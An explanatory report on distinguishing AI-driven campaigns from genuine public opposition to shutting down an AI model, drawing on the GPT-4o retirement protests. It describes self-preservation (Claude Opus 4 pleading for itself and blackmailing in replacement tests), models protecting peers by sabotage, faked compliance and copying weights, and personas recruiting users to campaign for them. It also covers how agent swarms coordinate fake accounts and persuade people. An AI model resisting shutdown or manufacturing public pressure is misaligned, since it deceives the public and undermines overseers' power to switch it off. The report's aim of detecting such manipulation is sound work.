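# Telling AI-run pressure campaigns from genuine public opposition to a model's shutdown

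## What has to be told apart

AI developers retire their models as newer ones replace them, and a regulator or legislature could also order a developer to switch one off. Users may object, sometimes in large numbers. AI systems can now write letters, run social media accounts and talk with huge numbers of users, so whoever makes the decision may have to work out whether the objections come from the public, from an AI (possibly the one facing shutdown) or from both. The methods for doing this come mostly from disinformation research, platforms' rules against fake accounts, and the practice of government agencies that collect public comments.

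Suppose a developer announces on a Monday that it will retire a popular chat model in six weeks. By Thursday, a petition has 80,000 names, a hashtag is climbing on X, and the offices of four legislators have called to pass on complaints from constituents. The developer must decide whether to delay, back down or carry on without knowing who is behind the opposition. Parts of this already happen. When OpenAI set a retirement date for its GPT-5.6 model in November 2026, fans complained that the replacement was worse, as Blake reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026).

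A petition gives the developer arguments and a head count. The arguments can be judged without knowing who made them. If the new model breaks a tool that blind users rely on, that is true even if a bot pointed it out. But 80,000 names carry weight only if roughly that many people care. The power to switch an AI system off is also a check on that system, and a model that could bring crowds to its own defence could weaken that check without hacking anything. Wrongly calling a campaign AI-run does harm too, because it silences people with a real interest. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* lists the loss to users who value a particular model among the downsides of retiring one. Calling those users bots is an easy way to stop listening to them, and people already use "bot" as a slur against political opponents, according to the Media Manipulation Casebook's *Definitions*,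 a glossary for researchers who study such campaigns.

### The basic terms

A shutdown is any decision by a developer or a public authority to retire, suspend or switch off an AI model. The model under review is the one whose shutdown is in question. Some shutdowns are much more final than others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make a model what it is) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so it could bring a retired model back.

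Opposition is organic when people form and voice it for their own reasons, even if it is not spontaneous. A union that asks 50,000 members to send the same postcard has produced organic opposition, provided the members know who is asking and agree. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguished three kinds of comment in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). Mass comments are those that members of the public send in large volumes, including organised batches in identical words. Computer-generated comments get their substance from software, and falsely attributed comments carry the name of someone who did not send them. ACUS warned that the last two kinds may mislead an agency, but said that mass participation is not in itself a problem. It left open how much weight, if any, an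 agency should give to the number of comments on one side.

Astroturfing is an organised campaign that hides its sponsor and poses as spontaneous public opinion. The word goes back to US senator Lloyd Bentsen, who in 1985 received a large number of letters against his plan to raise taxes on alcohol and responded with a remark about AstroTurf, a brand of synthetic grass (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026, *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity*). Under the definition in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019), political astroturfing requires central coordination and participants who pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. This pretence distinguishes astroturfing from the union's postcards.

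Platforms use a related term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, for accounts that act together while misleading others about who they are or who runs them. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy now reserves it for sophisticated operations in which false identities are central and the operators work to evade detection or appear authentic. In Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019), the company explained that it removes information operations because of what the accounts do on the platform, not because of who is behind them or what they post. A takedown can therefore confirm that a network deceived people without identifying who directed it.

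Seeding means starting a campaign, and amplification means enlarging one that already exists. The Media Manipulation Casebook describes a life cycle in which a small group plans a campaign and plants its material online, then outsiders such as journalists, politicians and activists react, and their reaction often decides whether it catches on. These outsiders can be sincere. Operators may also ask supporters to spread material through their personal accounts, a tactic that the Casebook calls distributed amplification and that activists with accurate information also use. A developer considering a shutdown needs to know whether the AI's involvement or the public's came first. If an AI inflated a petition that people had started, the developer can subtract the fake support and look at what remains. This may not work if an AI planted the petition and people then took it up, because there may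 be no fake support to subtract.

### Five explanations for the same wave

The most ordinary explanation for the developer's 80,000 names is independent public concern, meaning that many people heard the news, disliked it and said so on their own. They may well have thoughtful reasons, as Wu (2026) found in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, a study of 61,846 posts about the retirement of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

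Opposition may also come from an openly organised human campaign, which has a name, leaders and perhaps a template letter, and does not hide them. The #keep4o movement looks like one, at least on its face. Its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) gave a contact address and a list of grievances against OpenAI.

Astroturfing needs a sponsor with a motive, and several parties could have one when a model is retired. A company may have built its product on the model, or a state may want to embarrass the regulator that ordered the shutdown. AI can do most of the work in such a campaign without directing it. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) puts this in a separate category, coordinated synthetic personas, in which many accounts with distinct identities post aligned messages, still largely under the direction of human operators.

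In model-induced protest, people sincerely oppose a model's retirement partly because of how the model behaved, though it had no aim of saving itself. A chatbot whose training rewarded it for pleasing people will tend to back whatever its user wants. If the user is upset about the retirement, it may agree that the decision is unjust and help with a petition, much as it would help with an unrelated complaint. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT models, relays one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence its users to the point where they actively oppose its withdrawal.

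Whether a system aims to survive matters for what the developer should do next. A system that pursues its own survival is likely to look for another route when the developer blocks the first, while one that is merely agreeable is likely to stop causing trouble once the developer trains it to be less agreeable. The aim arguably makes no difference to the pressure itself, since the crowd is the same size either way and the model stays on if the developer gives in.

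In an AI-directed campaign, an AI system chooses the aim and the main steps. The literature on "AI swarms" comes closest to describing one. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that coordinate autonomously, infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy*, the Max Planck Society's summary of the later journal article, calls the danger synthetic consensus, the illusion that everyone is saying the same thing. But a swarm with little supervision can still be working for a person. Even the "goal-revising" swarm, the most autonomous grade in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, changes its intermediate objectives and reassigns tasks, so a human may still have set the final objective.

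The evidence on motive comes from tests. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement in fictional scenarios. It strongly preferred ethical means, but turned to worse ones when the scenario left it no others. This is enough to keep an AI-run campaign as a possible explanation, though arguing for itself in a test is very different from rallying the public.

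All five can be at work in the same week. A few users might start the petition after long, sympathetic conversations with the model. A fan group then circulates a template, and others sign because they read about the petition in the news. A company that depends on the model buys 5,000 fake signatures. Somebody tells an AI agent to find a cause and win support for it, and the agent chooses this one and opens forty accounts. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (2023) describes how state-run operations already mix orchestrated and organic behaviour by drawing on existing online crowds. A single verdict on the whole wave of opposition will therefore often be wrong about much of it. It is more useful for the developer to ask how much of the wave each explanation accounts for, and which part came first. When Meta enforces its rules against such mixtures,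 it removes the fake accounts and may let uninvolved people and communities stay.

### Five questions that need different evidence

Nobody can check directly whether a campaign was astroturfing. In *Beyond Disinformation*, Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty with online manipulation in general. They ask separately about the content, the actors and the coordination between them, and then whether anyone disclosed what was going on. They prefer to accumulate evidence because intent is usually impossible to verify directly. Opposition to a shutdown needs a slightly different set of questions.

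One question is whether the senders exist. Identity records would show that a person exists, but a real person's name can appear on a message they never sent, and only that person can say whether the message is theirs. Anonymity proves little either way. Malkamäki and colleagues point out that an anonymous account misrepresents itself only if it pretends to be somebody it is not.

The evidence for coordination is similar timing and content across many accounts, which doesn't by itself show whether those accounts are honest. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) treats coordination and inauthenticity as independent properties, since activists can coordinate under their own names and a troll can run a fake account alone. Automation is a third property, and earlier studies found that it had little or no correlation with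 coordination. Cinelli and colleagues judge that researchers have done well at detecting coordination but have had only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic. The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) classes grassroots movements and fandoms as authentic and harmless coordination, and the devoted users of a chat model look much like a fandom. Accounts can also behave alike without coordinating when they all react to the same event, such as a notice that a model will be retired on a set date.

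People tend to jump to the question of whether an AI wrote the text, but the answer helps least in telling an AI-run campaign from genuine opposition. The evidence for it is in the wording or in records of how someone produced the text.

Evidence of who started the campaign lies less in the messages than in payments, planning documents, account registrations and the earliest posts. Keller and colleagues, who studied a campaign by South Korea's intelligence service, stress that the scope and effect of astroturfing are hard to judge without "ground truth" such as the verified identity of the agents and instigators.

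An AI-run campaign may be the work of the model under review or of another AI. A sponsor could run its fake accounts on the model under review simply because that model is cheap, in which case the model would write all the posts without directing the campaign. The model could also plan a campaign and leave the writing to people or other software. Only records of what the model did, and on whose instructions, can help distinguish these cases.

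The table gives the answers one would expect if each explanation were the whole truth.

| Explanation | Do the senders exist? | Are they coordinated? | Did an AI write the text? | Who started it? | The model under review, or another AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent public concern | Yes | No, though they may react at the same time | Sometimes | Many people separately | Neither |
| Openly organised human campaign | Yes | Yes, openly | Sometimes | A group that gives its name | Neither |
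| Astroturfing | Some, all or none | Yes, covertly | Often | A hidden sponsor | Either, as a tool |
| Model-induced protest | Yes | Possibly | Often | Users, under the model's influence | The model under review, as a cause without an aim |
| AI-directed campaign | Some, all or none | Yes | Probably | An AI system | Either, as the director |

An invented case shows how little the answer to one question tells us about the next. Maria has used the model for two years to make sense of official letters, which she finds hard to read. When she hears that it will be retired, she writes an angry half-page to her representative, asks the model to tidy it up, and sends it. Her letter is an AI-assisted message. She is a real person who chose to send it, but the model under review wrote most of the final wording. If a detector flagged the letter as machine-written, it would be correct, but an official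 would still be wrong to throw it out as part of an AI campaign. If several hundred other users did the same thing that evening, their letters might share phrases and arrive within hours of each other. Software that looks for coordination could then group them together, even if none of the senders had ever been in touch.

In a second version of the case, Maria only asked when the model would go offline, and the model, unprompted, urged her to write to her representative and offered a draft. She agreed with the draft and sent it. The letter could be the same word for word, from the same address at the same hour, and she would truthfully confirm that she sent it. This time the model helped cause the protest, but it is still unclear whether it was pursuing an aim of its own. The difference between the two cases is in the chat log, which Maria may have kept. The developer, which is a party to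 the dispute, may also have a copy.

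## How an AI system could produce public pressure

In the second version of Maria's case, the model needed only an open conversation with her. Other ways of producing public pressure require things like an email account, false identities or money. An AI agent, a model that can act through tools like a browser or a mail program, therefore has more options than a plain chatbot. Whether a system can do something (capability) and whether it would do so without instructions (propensity) require separate evidence, and the evidence on capability is much better.

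### Persuading and helping the model's own users

A model can urge its users to protest its coming retirement only if it has information about it, which it can get from a web search or from the users. It can then raise the subject itself or argue against the decision when a user raises it. Its arguments can be practical rather than pleas for itself. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) defines shutdown avoidance as a behaviour in which a model objects on practical grounds when a user is thinking of replacing or scaling back an AI system. The model might cite the risks of a transition, the money already spent, lost institutional memory, weaker capabilities or the people who depend on the system. An aligned model would weigh the decision on its merits and offer to help with the transition.

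These objections are often good ones. If a clinic runs its appointment reminders on the model, a warning about the transition is sound advice that a human consultant would also give, so a single reply is weak evidence of a pressure campaign. Almost all the evidence of this route is in the chat logs, because the people who signed the petition are real.

An AI system might succeed in urging people to oppose a model's shutdown. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The AI systems moved people 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did and 4.6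 points further than elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

Most of the AI systems' persuasive advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached on its methods. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much it shifted people's views, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were accurate.

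Changing people's attitudes may not lead them to act, for example by signing a petition. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated, but also a study in which AI did get people to sign petitions. Their fourth experiment measured charitable giving. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a fundraiser from a UK canvassing firm, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

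When the researchers followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on giving after about four and a half months. This fading is a serious limit for anyone who wants to change public opinion permanently, but it matters less for a campaign against a retirement six weeks away, because signatures still count if the signers later lose interest.

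The numbers from these experiments are hard to apply to a model's own users because the researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade and paid people to talk with a stranger. Someone who has talked to the same model every day for a year may trust it more than the participants trusted their partner, while someone who opened it to fix a spreadsheet may ignore the plea. But the model wouldn't need a high success rate to gather many signatures. If it raised the subject with a million users and one in fifty signed, that would be 20,000 names, a quarter of the developer's petition.

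Drafting messages requires even less of the model, because the user often asks for the draft. It mainly reduces the effort of writing. A letter that would have taken Maria an evening now takes her two minutes, so people who care only mildly will write too. The model can also turn a complaint about a bad replacement into a demand to cancel the retirement. Phrases shared across many letters are one sign of model drafting, but the prompts and drafts in the chat logs are better evidence because they would show whether Maria asked for the demand or the model added it.

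A covert slant of this kind takes some skill. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports safety tests in which the model was told to secretly do something harmful while carrying out a harmless request. The model generally managed both tasks but made the harmful one obvious to the monitor. Anthropic has since released more capable models, so this result is weak evidence that a current model would be as clumsy.

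### Running false accounts

An AI imitating a crowd needs accounts that pass a platform's checks, email addresses or phone numbers to register them, and enough computing power to run them for weeks. The accounts can then post, reply to each other and sign petitions. The operation leaves registration, payment and login records, and patterns in how the accounts behave together. The platform holds most of this evidence, so the developer of the model under review would have to ask for it.

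In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), at the University of Southern California (USC), the University of Naples and Northwestern University, used a simulation to study whether AI agents could coordinate such accounts without a person managing them. They built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They told ten of the agents, the operators, to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only those ten had at the start. The other forty played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's side and half against it.

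The researchers varied how much information the operators had. In one condition the operators had a goal but no list of teammates, and in another they had the list too. In the most organised condition they met in a private channel every five rounds, reviewed how their posts had performed and proposed tactics, which a separate agent merged into a common plan. The researchers ran each condition three times, for 50 rounds each time, and the table gives the averages.

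| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | |
| Share of operators' comments that went to other operators | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 | |
| Similarity of original posts (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what pairs of accounts re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
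| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | |

Orlando and colleagues stress that giving agents a list of teammates did nearly as much as joint planning. They write that no condition gave the agents explicit guidelines for coordinating, but in their appendix they describe the prompt in the teammate condition as adding explicit instructions for coordination. Some of the rise from 82% to 96% in the share of re-shares that operators sent to one another may therefore come from following those instructions. Arguably the more interesting result is the 82%, which came from operators that did not know who their teammates were, presumably because they shared a goal and a hashtag and ran on the same model. Many copies of a model under review could likewise make the same case in the same words without exchanging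 messages.

The campaign mostly worked on those who already agreed with it. More than 80% of the sympathetic agents took up the hashtag after seeing only ten of the operators' posts, while the unsympathetic ones had to see far more. Ordinary users re-shared the operators' posts more often as the operators became better organised, but they didn't comment more, and the operators' audience didn't become more diverse. A popular model with devoted fans would start with a sympathetic audience.

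The simulation used very few agents, only fifty, and three runs per condition can't establish small differences. Ballon (2026) reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that the team later got consistent results with 500 agents. Ballon also reports that a person or organisation still sets the goal and picks the team before the agents take over. The agents therefore ran the simulated campaign, but people directed it by setting its aim.

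A second simulation is much larger. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, follow an influence campaign through ten stages, from studying the audience to a final evaluation. Operator agents post in public while a hidden manager agent reads their results and sends them directions. Every simulated civilian has a score from 0 to 10 on some topic, such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian comes across a relevant post, a language model judges the post and a fixed rule moves the score by

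$$\Delta = p \times \tau \times u \times r \times \lambda \times d \times \gamma$$

Here *p* is how persuasive the judge rates the post, *τ* is the civilian's trust in its source, *u* is a weight for that civilian, *r* is a discount for repeated exposure, *λ* is how fast scores on the topic can move, *d* is the direction of the post, and *γ* is the judge's confidence. The rule then keeps the score between 0 and 10.

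Olejnik and colleagues ran each of two campaigns 13 times with 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators, and compared the results with matched runs that had no operators. Compared with those runs, one campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132 points, and the other lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336 points. In both, about half of the civilians interacted with an operator. By the end, the campaign's topic made up 43% of the measured civilian posts in the institutions campaign and 4% in the other, but the researchers didn't track this in the runs without operators, so it is unclear how much of the discussion the campaigns caused. A separate run showed that the software could handle 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators.

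These shifts amount to between 1% and 3% of the scale and depend on the formula, which builds in the assumption that a persuasive post from a trusted source changes minds. The same language model, Gemma 4 31B, also wrote the posts and judged how persuasive they were. Olejnik and colleagues warn that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion. The results do show that agents can run every stage of a campaign and reach a large audience with their posts, at least when one account in eleven belongs to the campaign.

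Both simulations skip getting accounts and keeping them, which may be the hardest part of a campaign. The operators start with working accounts, and neither imitation platform has moderators who look for fake ones. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about persuasion in general, that an AI still has to get past authentication and verification systems before it can reach anybody.

### Reaching officials, journalists and go-betweens

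Any AI agent with a list of addresses and access to email or a web form can write to legislators. If the agent writes in its own name, the official gets one letter from an AI and can judge its arguments. The agent creates a false show of public pressure when it signs letters as forty constituents. The obvious places to look for evidence are the mail server's records and the agent's action log, which also contains the agent's instructions.

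An AI system could start a national news story with one email to a journalist. Suppose an agent sends a reporter a list of disabled users whom the model's retirement would hurt. The reporter calls six of them, confirms what they say and publishes. The article is accurate and the anger that follows is genuine, but an AI prompted both. The only evidence of the AI's role may be the original email, which the reporter might have good reasons to keep confidential.

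An AI could also persuade or pay other people to do the work. It might hire a freelancer to build a petition site, or offer talking points to a popular streamer. This leaves unusually good evidence, because payments leave records and a freelancer can testify about who hired them and for what. But the freelancer may not know that the client was an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell their participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and many online jobs are arranged and completed entirely in text.

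### Would a model do any of this unasked?

The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, in which the model played an assistant at a fictional company. The testers gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation starts), they told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

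According to Anthropic, the model preferred ethical means, such as "emailing pleas to key decisionmakers". To elicit blackmail, the testers had to limit its options to blackmail or accepting replacement. Under those conditions, the model blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its successor shared its values and was more capable.

The pleas matter more here than the blackmail that made the headlines. The model made them when it had other options, so the usual complaint that the testers left it no choice applies much less. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the model pleaded, and a plea to the person in charge is very different from a public campaign. The recipient knows who sent the plea and is free to ignore it. To pose as forty constituents, the model would have to deceive people for weeks.

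In other tests, Opus 4 sometimes sent bulk emails to the media and law enforcement when testers gave it evidence of egregious wrongdoing by its users, access to a command line, and an instruction such as "take initiative". A model that treated its own retirement as a comparable wrong might do the same, but Anthropic doesn't report seeing this.

Anthropic doesn't think the self-preserving behaviour reflects a tendency in ordinary use. Opus 4 nearly always described its actions openly. The company argues that it probably hasn't missed many subtler attempts, because it would then expect to have caught some half-hidden ones, and it found none. This argument is reasonable for Opus 4, which was bad at hiding things, but weaker for models that are better at it.

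*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a study by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, found related behaviour in eight more recent models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers gave each model a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI, its "peer", and information about their past interactions. They never asked the models to protect the peer, but all eight sometimes did, by slipping errors into their answers, disabling shutdown mechanisms, pretending to comply or copying the peer's weights elsewhere. The behaviour was strongest towards cooperative peers, with rates of up to 99%, though rates that high were not typical. The models also protected themselves more when a peer was present.

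None of this is an appeal to the public, but it adds other AIs to the list of suspects, since they might act on behalf of the model under review. Even without a campaign, a legislator's office would overestimate the opposition if it used an AI to count and summarise letters about a shutdown and that AI slipped in errors that favoured the model.

The main objection to the study concerns what causes the behaviour. Duke University's *I'm sorry Hal I can't say that* (2026) gives two explanations that involve neither friendship nor sentience. The models may have absorbed patterns of loyalty and survival from human writing, or their safety training, which forbids causing harm, may overgeneralise to the "harm" of deleting another AI. Rogelberg's *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026) reports that the researchers themselves suggested a general aversion to harming other agents and "something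 resembling AI solidarity" as possible explanations. These explanations don't make the behaviour go away, but they affect where we should expect it. If models are copying stories, it should appear mostly in situations that resemble a story about an AI in danger, whereas overgeneralised safety training could also produce it in routine administrative work, such as closing down an old customer-service bot.

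A second objection is that such things rarely happen outside tests. Rogelberg notes that in August 2025, after a study in which models from several developers blackmailed people and leaked secrets, Anthropic said it had not seen this kind of misalignment in Claude's actual deployment. Anthropic said this before the peer-preservation study, and it has an interest in the answer. Rogelberg also cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 cases in which the system went against the user's intentions or acted deceptively or covertly. That is roughly one case per 260 transcripts, and the count includes conduct unrelated to shutdown.

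### How far the tests carry over to deployed models

The shutdown tests point to a real risk even if the models were role-playing, as people often say when dismissing the tests. A model with access to email that sends a message because it is continuing a story about a threatened AI has still sent the message. Role-play is a good objection to the rates, though, because the 84% figure describes a situation that combined a threat of replacement, a compromising secret, a nudge to think about goals and no honest way out, and few deployed models will ever face all of these at once.

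A company's internal agent might not encounter the same cues in a real retirement, but a chat model's users could supply them by arriving upset, describing the retirement as a death and asking what they can do to stop it. Anthropic's results suggest that this could be enough to prompt a model to act. In one group of tests, a model given notes implying that it had already copied itself out of the company's servers generally carried on with the escape or with making money afterwards. Anthropic attributed this to excessive deference to what looked like instructions from the model's earlier self. A model that defers so readily to cues in its context could easily cause model-induced protest.

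The agents in the simulations campaigned because researchers told them to, so the simulations provide no evidence on whether a model would start a campaign itself. The audiences were also language models, and people may be harder to persuade. Only Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion on people, and they too instructed the models to persuade. None of this work tests the link between a model's tendency to resist shutdown and its ability to mobilise people. An experiment could tell a model that it will be retired, let it talk to ordinary users without instructing it to persuade anyone, and count how often it asks them to object.

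None of these studies documents a public campaign that an AI directed against its own shutdown. Some real cases come closer than the simulations do. Chatbot personas have asked users to speak up for them, and in August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer. A thorough search of public reports could still miss a campaign that a model ran through private conversations, because the decisive evidence would be in chat logs that outsiders never see. A large network of false accounts would be harder to hide, because platforms look for them.

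## What protests against model retirements have looked like

The best-documented protests against a model's retirement concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and kept as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI reversed its first attempt to retire the model within days of the protests, but went through with the second. Researchers have studied what the protesters wrote, but not whether they acted on their own, so there is less evidence about whether GPT-4o was involved.

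### Two attempts to retire GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and took GPT-4o away from most ChatGPT users without warning. According to Wu, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, describes thousands of users posting petitions, testimonials and complaints within hours. OpenAI soon gave in and restored GPT-4o, but only for paying users. The #keep4o movement says access came back within 48 hours, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, writes that chief executive Sam Altman announced the change days after the launch.

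The dispute continued while the model was in service. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It said it had restored GPT-4o in August because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It also said that it had since built what they liked into newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

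Quiroz-Gutierrez calculated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The #keep4o movement objected to the percentage because most of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users had free accounts and couldn't select GPT-4o. That is a fair objection to using the percentage as a measure of the model's popularity, but it doesn't reduce the number of devoted users, and even 100,000 people could produce a very large protest without bots.

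Users protested GPT-4o's retirement by sending handwritten letters to San Francisco and posting videos of themselves in tears, according to a press release from the protest movement. When OpenAI CEO Sam Altman appeared live on a podcast, the host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. The movement surveyed 604 users, collected more than 1,070 testimonials and called for a mass cancellation of subscriptions on February 13. Some users tried to build their own copies through OpenAI's API, which lets outside programmers use its models. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on schedule.

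In the press release, the movement also alleges that after the January announcement OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions so that the model would present the move to a newer model as "positive, safe, and beneficial". The movement is a party to the dispute, so its word alone can't establish this. If this is true, OpenAI was using GPT-4o to reduce opposition to the shutdown, and anyone who examines the model's influence on its users would need to look for efforts to reduce opposition as well as efforts to increase it.

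### What the two main studies measured

Lai and Wu both collected public posts on X that carried the #keep4o hashtag, but at very different scales.

| | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Period | August 6–14, 2025 | August 1, 2025 to March 31, 2026 |
| Posts | 1,482, all in English | 61,846 in 38 languages, 57,419 of them clear enough to classify |
| Accounts | 381 | 6,270 |
| Mean posts per account | 3.89 | 9.86 |
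| Replies | Kept | Left out, along with reposts and quote posts |
| Who classified the posts | Two researchers | GPT-4o mini, a language model |

Lai examined why people were upset and found that about 13% of the posts showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning that the writer had built GPT-4o into their work. One creative professional described losing a business partner. About 27% showed relational attachment, in which the writer treated the model as a friend or companion, and 6% showed both. Nearly 59% of the posts fitted none of the study's ten categories, so these percentages reflect what people mentioned in a short post and don't measure how many users depended on GPT-4o.

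Wu classified what users were asking for. Of the posts with an explicit demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% wanted GPT-4o kept or restored, and about 13% objected to how others portrayed the users, a category that includes complaints about being dismissed as fake accounts or spam. Of all the classifiable posts, 11% were mainly about organising, such as passing on petitions.

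Wu's percentages are less precise than their decimal places make them look. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model that people were defending, classified the posts. So far Wu has checked only the coding of users' reasons, using one human researcher and five language models on 200 posts. Agreement between the human and the majority of the models, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the six main reasons. That is good enough to trust the broad pattern but not to rank categories a few percentage points apart.

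Neither study tests whether accounts coordinated, whether software ran them or whether an AI wrote the posts. Lai kept posts from automated accounts because the aim was to describe everything said under the hashtag. Wu left out replies, reposts and quote posts to get at independent opinions. That makes sense for Wu's purpose, but a coordination test needs those posts because they show who boosted or answered whom. Someone would have to collect the data again, and users may have deleted some of it by now.

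The number of posts per author is weak evidence of who was behind the volume. In Lai's data, 55% of accounts posted only once, but the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of all the posts, and one account posted 79 times in nine days. A bot could do that, and so could someone who had just lost what they thought of as their best friend. Wu's mean of 9.86 posts per account is little more than one a month, but the mean would be the same whether everyone had posted about ten times or a few hundred people had posted constantly. It is safest to count accounts instead of posts. Lai's 1,482 posts came from at most 381 people, and fewer if anyone ran more than one account.

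How OpenAI removed the model also seems to have shaped the protest. In Lai's data, 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The figure was 51.6% among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, but there were only 31 of these. Everyone in the data had already joined the protest by using the hashtag, so the study can't show what made people join, although the #keep4o movement cites it as proof that users who lose their choice are twice as likely to join the resistance. The results do suggest that users will talk more about their rights when a developer gives them no say.

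### Personas that recruit their users

Lai and Wu studied users' public posts, not what GPT-4o told them in private. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which Lopez published in September 2025, is the most detailed account of what the model said. Lopez searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand and found a pattern that became much more common in early April 2025. A user announces that their chatbot has "awakened". Within weeks the account posts about almost nothing else, and the chatbot writes more and more of the posts. Lopez calls the characters the chatbots play spiral personas, because they write constantly about spirals, recursion and their own awareness.

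The user and the persona then usually start a project together. Many write "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and spread them online. Others make "spores", files that describe a particular persona in enough detail to bring it back later or on another company's model. Some write long manifestos that they hope will end up in the training data of future models, and some campaign for AI rights. Lopez is most comfortable with the rights campaigns because they are mostly open and usually match what the user already believes. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half produced the intended kind of persona.

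This is fairly close to what a campaign against a shutdown would need. A chatbot persuades someone to speak for it, gives them the text and asks them to recruit others. Lopez connects it directly to the August protests, writing that GPT-4o "inspired a successful campaign to get it back online". Lopez at first thought the model had stumbled on the tactic by luck, but later became less sure. Even so, Lopez thinks it most likely that the behaviour mostly emerged without anyone planning it and that the personas are typically not malicious.

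The evidence has serious gaps. Lopez searched for accounts that fit the pattern and gives no count of them, so nobody can tell whether it affected hundreds of people or hundreds of thousands. Lopez traces the vast majority of cases to GPT-4o, but also estimates that GPT-4o handled 65% of ChatGPT queries at the time, so most cases of almost any ChatGPT behavior would involve GPT-4o. Lopez found only a few full transcripts, and in many of those the user had started by pasting in a seed, so the user had asked for the persona before it made any requests.

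One reader replied to the essay that if people believe a sentient being is in trouble, posting on its behalf is misguided altruism, and the idea of an infection adds nothing. Lopez answered that the users' good motives don't change how the personas behave, and that many users were also moved by an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged. The disagreement matters less to a shutdown decision than it seems to, because in both accounts real people are acting on a belief about the model. If the model gave them that belief, their protest is model-induced, however kind their motives are.

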